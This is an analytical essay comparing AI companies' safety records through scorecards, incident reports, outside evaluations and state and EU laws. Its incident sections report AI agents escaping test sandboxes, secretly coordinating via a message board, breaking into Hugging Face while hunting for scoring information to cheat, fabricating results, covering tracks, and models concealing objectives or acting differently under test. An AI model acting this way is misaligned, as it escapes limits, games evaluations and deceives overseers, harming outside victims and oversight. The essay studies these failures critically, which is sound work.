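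Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then graded the companies from A to F. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The grading sheets described what each letter meant. For safety frameworks, a C meant a basic framework without clear thresholds or detail about governance, and an F meant no credible framework. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then took the unweighted average of the six domains as the overall score. Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

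### The grades

An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0, and a plus or minus moves the value by about 0.3. The Future of Life Institute published these results:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
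| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The overall letter grades are less informative than the scores. The institute appears to round down, since Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) for a 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI got an F for a 0.65, which is closer to a D-. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would fail. OpenAI also has a C in the report's table but a C+ in its text.

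A bigger problem is that people may read the ranking as a list of companies from safest to most dangerous. The reviewers graded precautions and openness, so their grades are closer to a measure of how likely a company's safeguards are to fail than of how much harm its models could do. The institute failed Mistral and ranked Anthropic first, but wrote in its report that Anthropic has the strongest model and is arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. Like company A in the first section's example, a company can have better safeguards than a rival and still be just as dangerous. The grades are more useful for finding out which precautions a company is missing.

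### What the low marks for existential safety rest on

Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, mainly because of what they have not published. To meet the strategy indicator, a company needs a detailed technical plan that is very likely to keep superhuman systems under control, clear criteria for halting development, defences against attacks by terrorists and states, and protection against insiders who might use such a system to seize power. The institute's staff found no explicit strategy for control at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and no numerical estimate of how likely their methods are to fail. These three did better than the rest only because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers.

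The reviewers also doubted that the research would be enough. One argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can detect a problem without preventing it. Another doubted that training models to do what people intend is enough, because in some of the worst harms so far, such as chatbots feeding a user's delusions, the model arguably follows the user too willingly. Reviewers also objected that the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause.

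Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, wants proof that companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Every company falls so far short of this standard that the difference between a D+ and an F hardly matters.

The low marks are good evidence that no company has published a convincing plan, but weaker evidence that disaster is likely. The risk of disaster depends on whether superhuman systems are coming soon and are hard to control, and the scorecards can't settle either question. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology could accept that the plans are missing and still think their absence unimportant.

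### Changing the weights

A person who thinks extinction matters more than anything else might want existential safety to count for much more than a sixth of the total, while a sceptic might want to leave it out. The published letters allow a rough check. If w is the weight on existential safety, and the other five domains share the rest equally, then:

**Total = w × existential safety + (1 − w) × average of the other five domains**

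Anthropic's D+ for existential safety is worth 1.30, and its other five grades average 2.80. If existential safety counts for half of the total, Anthropic's total is 0.5 × 1.30 + 0.5 × 2.80 = 2.05.

| Company | Existential safety left out | Counts for a sixth | Counts for half | Nothing else counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.80 | 2.55 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| OpenAI | 2.26 | 2.10 | 1.78 | 1.30 |
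| Google DeepMind | 2.14 | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Meta | 1.26 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The totals at a weight of one sixth are a little below the published scores because the letters hide fractions of a grade.

Giving existential safety more weight lowers every total but doesn't change the order of these four companies, except that Anthropic and OpenAI tie if it is the only domain counted. Anthropic has or shares the best grade in all six domains, so almost no choice of weights would move it out of first place. Someone who fears extinction can therefore use the index to argue that the whole industry is failing, but not that Anthropic takes fewer precautions than its rivals.

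Changing the weight on current harms affects the order more. If current harms count for half, Alibaba (1.09) and Z.ai (1.02) overtake Meta (0.91) in the middle of the table. Meta got a D- in that domain, where one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

### Objections to the method

The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it cannot independently verify their claims, so it has to assume official reports are truthful. It could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A method like this can also fail to detect that a documented safeguard isn't running, as happened with Anthropic's filters on contractors' conversations.

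The five companies that answered the survey rank in the top five places, and the four that didn't answer rank in the bottom four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or companies may lose marks for not answering, and it's impossible to tell from the published grades which matters more. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in an edition when it didn't return the survey. But the institute had also just added an indicator for serious incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale.

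Companies get credit on two of the ten information-sharing indicators for co-operating or agreeing with the institute, one for answering the survey and the other for endorsing the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. If all ten indicators counted equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, or about 0.13 points. That is too little to explain Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI, but it could easily explain Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba, because Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement.

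Mistral, a French company that releases open models, came last. It told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework does not suit its approach, NDTV reported. It argued in a statement printed in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need. It added that there is also a risk in letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

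Mistral is right about some of the indicators. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once customers have the weights. But an open developer can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities, and Mistral got an F in all three of those domains. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer can't recall it. The three Chinese companies also release open models, and all ranked above Mistral.

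The institute's politics are another reason for caution. Axios notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one or two severe reviewers lowered a company's grade. These facts cast more doubt on how low the grades are than on how the companies rank. Opponents of a race to superintelligence have no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, and the institute publishes its evidence so that readers can disagree with the panel.

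The reviewers seem to have applied an uneven standard to military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed such work only in Anthropic's case, citing its work for the Pentagon and a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. The reported link is serious, but a fair comparison would have weighed the other three companies' military work too, especially as Anthropic had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

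### Other scorecards

Researchers at Stanford University publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their models. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports average scores of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, with major gaps on training data, computing power and what happens after release. An average can also fall because researchers add companies or ask harder questions, so these figures don't show that every company became more secretive.

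An average of 40 is compatible with Anthropic's B+ for information sharing because the two indices measure different things. A company can earn marks from the Future of Life Institute by publishing its chatbot's standing instructions and signing voluntary commitments, even if it keeps its training data secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. If so, any scorecard that assumes official reports are truthful has a serious weakness.

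SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks, though its own panel did the scoring. Agreement between the two organisations about a company is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations. Even a good framework shows only what a company has promised. The institute's reviewers compared companies' whistleblowing policies with their conduct and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not lived up to their policies.

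Two measures that appeared at the start of December 2026 test how models behave. The first comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and is explained in its *Toward a safer future* (2026). Testers give a model harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects. The score combines how often the model refuses the harmful requests with how often it answers the harmless ones, and the refusals count for more. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. One of the five sets of tests also uses common tricks for getting round a model's refusals.

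Artificial Analysis tests only for harms that nearly everyone condemns, leaving bias, manipulation and the malicious use of software tools for later versions. The other measure covers models acting as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading models differ greatly in how they behave as agents, and that open models do worst.

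Mistral's objection applies to behaviour tests too. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's service, but runs open models itself without separate safety filters. This is a reasonable way to measure what a determined criminal could get from a model, because a criminal wouldn't install filters. The result is less relevant to a bank that runs an open model behind its own filters.

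A model that behaves well in a test may not do so elsewhere. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on one safety benchmark under normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to break its defences. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. Testing a public model also gives no information about a more capable one that the company uses only internally.

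Which scorecard to use depends on the decision. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child should look mainly at tests of how chatbots behave. Someone worried about what happens inside a company before it releases a model has to rely more on the company's policies and record, even though the company controls much of that evidence.

### What a company's own warning is worth

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, includes the warning about existential risks among many other risks. CBS News counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that they also include competition, regulation, a dispute with the Pentagon and the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive.

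Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks before they go public. This protects them legally, because investors can sue over a serious risk that a company concealed, while listing one that never materialises does them little harm. David Hsu of the Wharton School thought this filing was different, and said the risk was not an ordinary technology risk. They may both be right, since a long list of risks can be routine even if one of the risks is unusual.

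How much a warning should change anyone's mind depends on whether a safe company would have printed it too. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer has a serious safety problem. Suppose also that 95 per cent of developers with such a problem would print a general warning, and so would 90 per cent of developers without one. These figures are invented. After reading the warning, the investor should put the chance at:

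**(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.21**

The warning raises the estimate by only one percentage point. A more specific admission should raise it from 20 per cent to 50 if 60 per cent of developers with a problem would make it, but only 15 per cent of those without one would.

The prospectus's general warning about existential risk is probably close to uninformative, but other parts describe things that are already happening. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. The company also says that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Legal caution may have prompted these statements too, but a company whose models showed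 no such behaviour would have had little reason to write them. They are also a reason to trust behaviour tests less, including those that Anthropic's models pass.

Even specific admissions do not show that Anthropic is more dangerous than rivals that have filed no prospectus. Concluding that it is would be disclosure bias, the error of assuming that a company has more problems because it reports more.

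Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The price an insurer charges for such cover, or its refusal to offer it, would be better evidence of the danger than Anthropic's statement, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money.

The warning adds little to an estimate of the danger, but it is much better evidence of what Anthropic's managers knew. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization", so its managers could hardly claim after a catastrophe that nobody had foreseen it. Their knowledge matters when deciding whether the company is doing wrong. Warning investors is also not the same as getting the public's consent. Investors who read the prospectus can decide not to buy the shares, but most of the people who would bear the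 risk have no such choice.

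## What incidents, outside tests and insiders show

Scorecards are based mostly on what companies publish about their precautions. In the summer of 2026, some of those precautions failed, and outsiders learned a lot about how they failed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems to learn what safeguards they need. It runs the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions away from the outside world. In July, AI agents got out of their sandboxes during one of these tests and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. They obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on a research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the break-in.

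METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR concluded that they were mainly after information about how the test would be scored. They already had a way to produce the answers, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those answers, so the attack gained them nothing even as a way to cheat.

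Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. That was quick measured from when OpenAI's security team noticed, but it was ten days after the break-in and ten weeks after an agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents, on 12 May.

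Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had chances to catch the problem sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the managers who dealt with it did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the board. They then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

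OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is for the version in use in late August, and the version available in July may have performed worse. Anthropic's filters on contractors' conversations similarly gave no protection where they were not running.

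OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tool access. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also tightened its sandboxes, paused some training, and begun training models to stop when a task is impossible.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public may therefore have learned of the earliest case three months or more after it happened. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had meant to seal the test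 environments off from the internet and that METR is now investigating. Meta has also reported misbehaving agents, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes Anthropic's and Meta's cases as smaller than OpenAI's.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents escaped from sandboxes, some made up results, and some tried to cover their tracks.

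### Which faults belong to one company

One way to assign fault is to ask whether another developer would have failed the same way in the same position. Cheating by agents seems to be common across the industry. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve this.

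The test was also part of the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR says that the test's developers had included impossible tasks by accident. Any company using the test would have had the same trouble. The agents also got past OpenAI's defences through previously unknown flaws in another firm's software.

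But those flaws do not explain why the May warning never reached the people who needed it, or why OpenAI left its monitors off. OpenAI was responsible for both failures, and we learn more about the company from them than from anything else in the incident.

Contractors also make companies harder to compare. Companies hire outside specialists to test their models, and one badly configured test could cause incidents at several of them. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that other incidents, involving the UK AI Security Institute and the contractor Irregular, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. A developer should check its contractors' work, but when the same contractor's mistake affects two companies, outsiders learn more about the contractor than about how the companies differ.

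### Correcting for disclosure bias

Counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because they differ in how much they disclose. A rough correction is:

**Estimated incidents = incidents reported ÷ share of incidents published**

Suppose one firm publishes 90 per cent of its incidents and another publishes 10 per cent. If the first reports three incidents, it has had about three (3 ÷ 0.9 = 3.3). If the second reports one, it has had about ten (1 ÷ 0.1 = 10). The second has had about three times as many incidents, but a simple count of reports would make the first look three times as accident-prone.

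The estimate for the secretive firm is also very uncertain. If each incident has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that exactly one does is 10 per cent for a firm with one incident and 14 per cent for a firm with thirty. A single public incident is therefore slightly more likely if the firm has had thirty incidents than if it has had one. A firm with ten incidents would have none become public about 35 per cent of the time, so a clean record at a secretive company is very weak evidence of safety.

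Companies can publish only what they notice. If the open firm notices half of its incidents and publishes 90 per cent of those, the public hears of 45 per cent, and three reports suggest six or seven incidents. This is a realistic worry, because OpenAI's security team took more than two months to discover what its agents were doing. Some firms also run far more tests than others and will have more accidents for that reason alone.

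Outsiders rarely know what share of its incidents a company publishes, but they can sometimes estimate it from incidents that victims and researchers find independently. If the company had already published four out of five such incidents, it probably publishes at most 80 per cent of the total. The true share is likely to be lower, because incidents that affect outsiders are the hardest to hide.

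The Hugging Face attack would count against OpenAI on this measure, since the victim published first. OpenAI deserves some credit for naming itself when Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was, although a police investigation might have identified it anyway. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The Indian Express that because reporting is still voluntary, he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented. If every company had to report, the counts would be much easier to compare.

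### What METR could and could not check

Outside investigators can reduce this problem if they see a company's records. METR's Frontier Risk Report comes closest to comparing companies, because four of them gave METR access to their best internal models and to unpublished information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. Two months later, OpenAI's agents did something close to that. METR's conclusion covers all four companies, so it is good evidence of a shared danger but little help in ranking them.

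Companies can also decline to take part in outside tests. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments up to September 2026, and the developers took part in 19. The other three examined open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Outsiders can test open models without permission, but a company with closed models can refuse them access to its internal ones.

Companies that do co-operate have often let outsiders test only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. Testing the model alone would not have revealed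 that OpenAI's monitors were off.

METR's inquiry at OpenAI went further, but OpenAI set the scope. Three METR researchers spent six days on the premises, after planning for two. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR therefore did not check OpenAI's account of the missed warning in May. OpenAI had little reason to invent something so embarrassing, but it may have left out more damaging facts.

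The researchers relied on AI models to read much of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the models were "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents they were investigating.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges in a footnote that it needs good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR says this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. If this pressure changed the report, it probably made it gentler, so the damaging findings deserve more trust than the reassuring ones.

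METR has contradicted companies that gave it access. It criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report, then published a second review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, METR published what may be its most important finding about a single company. It had spent about 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR studied computing power, staff surveys and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

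METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the change to AI doing research work. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but was not confident about this. Staff said that AI was mostly assisting people, with signs that it would soon do more on its own.

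There is good evidence that research has sped up, but the evidence that its speed has doubled is weaker than the headlines suggested. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which much research doesn't have.

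One way to cross the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's policy is for AI to double the speed of the company's research. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought it might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

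METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration of AI development overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

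Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but the company left out its own doubt where it mattered most. That is a fairly small mark against its candour. Outsiders know about the omission only because Anthropic let METR compare the two versions, and no outsider has published a similar comparison for OpenAI or Google. Treating the omission as proof that Anthropic is less candid than its rivals would therefore be another case of disclosure bias.

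Readers also have to take much of METR's case on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is reasonable, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

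### How far the embedded evaluators have got

In September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on the same day to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic has gone further so far, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and announcing on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and SecureBio is also working as an evaluator. McCandlish says the work behind the report on research speed was separate from this scheme and began well before it.

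Accenture is an odd choice for a job that requires independence. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but it could still lose business by writing a harsh report.

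OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which asked only for independent external auditors or evaluators.

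Giving evaluators access will not achieve much if companies can ignore what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and report the results publicly. A company that lets evaluators publish a finding that one of its claims is false gives outsiders much better evidence than one that only grants access.

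### What departing staff can tell us

Embedded evaluators need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their phones would be searched. His account is second-hand, and the company had just fired him. But if it is even partly true, evaluators at OpenAI will hear less than they should.

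Insiders can know things that no scorecard or test will reveal, such as whether managers overrule safety staff or whether a written policy affects daily work. But their knowledge can be limited or out of date. An engineer may see only one team, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for just four months. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so his criticism of the company over that incident counts as an informed outsider's opinion.

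Insiders' testimony is better evidence of what happened at their company than of whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. They may have seen stronger models than the public has, but nobody has seen the system they are worried about.

Critics who leave can lose unvested shares, friends and future jobs. Accepting those losses is a sign of sincerity, but it reveals nothing about the people who were unwilling to accept them. Suppose that 20 people leave each of two companies convinced that it is unsafe. At the first, they can speak freely, and eight do. At the second, they have signed non-disparagement agreements and would lose their shares if they criticised the company. Only one speaks. The first company then appears to have eight times as many worried former staff as the second, but only because the second silenced its critics.

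Even without such terms, insiders' public statements are a skewed sample of their views. Worried people are more likely to leave, and contented people who leave seldom say so publicly. Those who stay have salaries and shares that make it easier to believe all is well. Hubinger's and Marks's support for Coxon was useful because, as current employees, they had reasons to stay quiet. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss his fear as the view of the few who quit, though it is still evidence about the technology more than about how Anthropic compares with other companies.

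People who have worked at two companies are better placed to make that comparison. Coxon is one of them, but one person's impression of two large companies is weak evidence. Accounts from several such people on different teams would be far more persuasive.

### Which evidence separates companies best

For telling safer companies from more dangerous ones, these kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, from best to worst:

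1. Investigations by outsiders who can see internal records and publish what they find. They would be better still if investigators asked every company the same questions.
2. The way a company handled a serious incident, including how soon staff noticed, whether warnings reached someone who could act, and whether its safeguards were switched on.
3. Outside tests of several companies' models under the same conditions. These say more about the models than about how the companies look after them.
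4. Specific claims by insiders that somebody else can check, especially from people who have worked at more than one company.
5. The number of incidents a company has disclosed. Without some idea of the share it publishes, this can easily put the companies in the wrong order.

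## The tests regulators and governments apply

In the main AI safety laws, lawmakers decide which developers to regulate chiefly by how much computing power they use and how much money they make, because these figures are easier to get than an outside investigation of each developer, which lawmakers can't wait for. Governments also judge companies individually. The United States did this twice with Anthropic in 2026, and the company disputed the grounds both times.

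### What brings a developer under the law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (basic calculations), though the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

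California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of both laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

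| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
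| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million (December 2025 version) | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, with fines possible since August | Yes, since January | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No, starts 1 January 2027 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million in California, or 0.002 per cent of revenue, and $1.5 billion in the EU. A company that broke California's law many times could pay more, but a single fine would hardly affect its decisions.

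Only Illinois requires regular audits. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says that auditors must have no financial interest in the developer and that the developer must publish a redacted report. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because it requires disclosure but doesn't let the state decide which models are good or bad.

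### What the laws count as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The nearest equivalent in EU law, systemic risk, has no minimum number of deaths and includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

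New York's original bill was narrower than California's in that it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under California's wording, a developer also has to plan for disasters that are foreseeable but unlikely.

California's single-incident rule excludes many of the harms that worry people who think AI is already dangerous. For example, a chatbot that contributed to 500 serious injuries, one user at a time, would fall outside the definition.

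The law might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had used deception to subvert the company's controls or monitoring, and had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute both conditions. The 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that fails to notice one for two months has not missed the deadline.

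The public won't see any reports companies file, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymous totals. Officials will be able to compare companies' incident counts, but outsiders will depend on voluntary disclosure.

### Why laws use size as a stand-in for danger

The computing power used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. SB 53 directs officials to review its thresholds every year and to favour ones that are simple, predictable and open to outside checks. Capability tests are much less convenient because they come after training, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

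Revenue has less to do with danger than compute does. In the formula for residual risk, compute gives some idea of C, the chance that a company's system can cause serious harm. Revenue mostly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that such companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need another law.

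Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue uses investors' money to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

**6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁶**

The start-up is just over the compute threshold in California's SB 53 but far below the revenue threshold. It has to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblowers' rights. It does not have to publish a safety framework, summarise any tests for catastrophic risks, or tell the state about the dangers of using the model internally. Nor does it have to find out whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

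The law's fines also apply only to large developers, so the attorney general couldn't fine the start-up even if it hid an incident. The revenue test uses the previous year's figure, so a start-up whose revenue jumped to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

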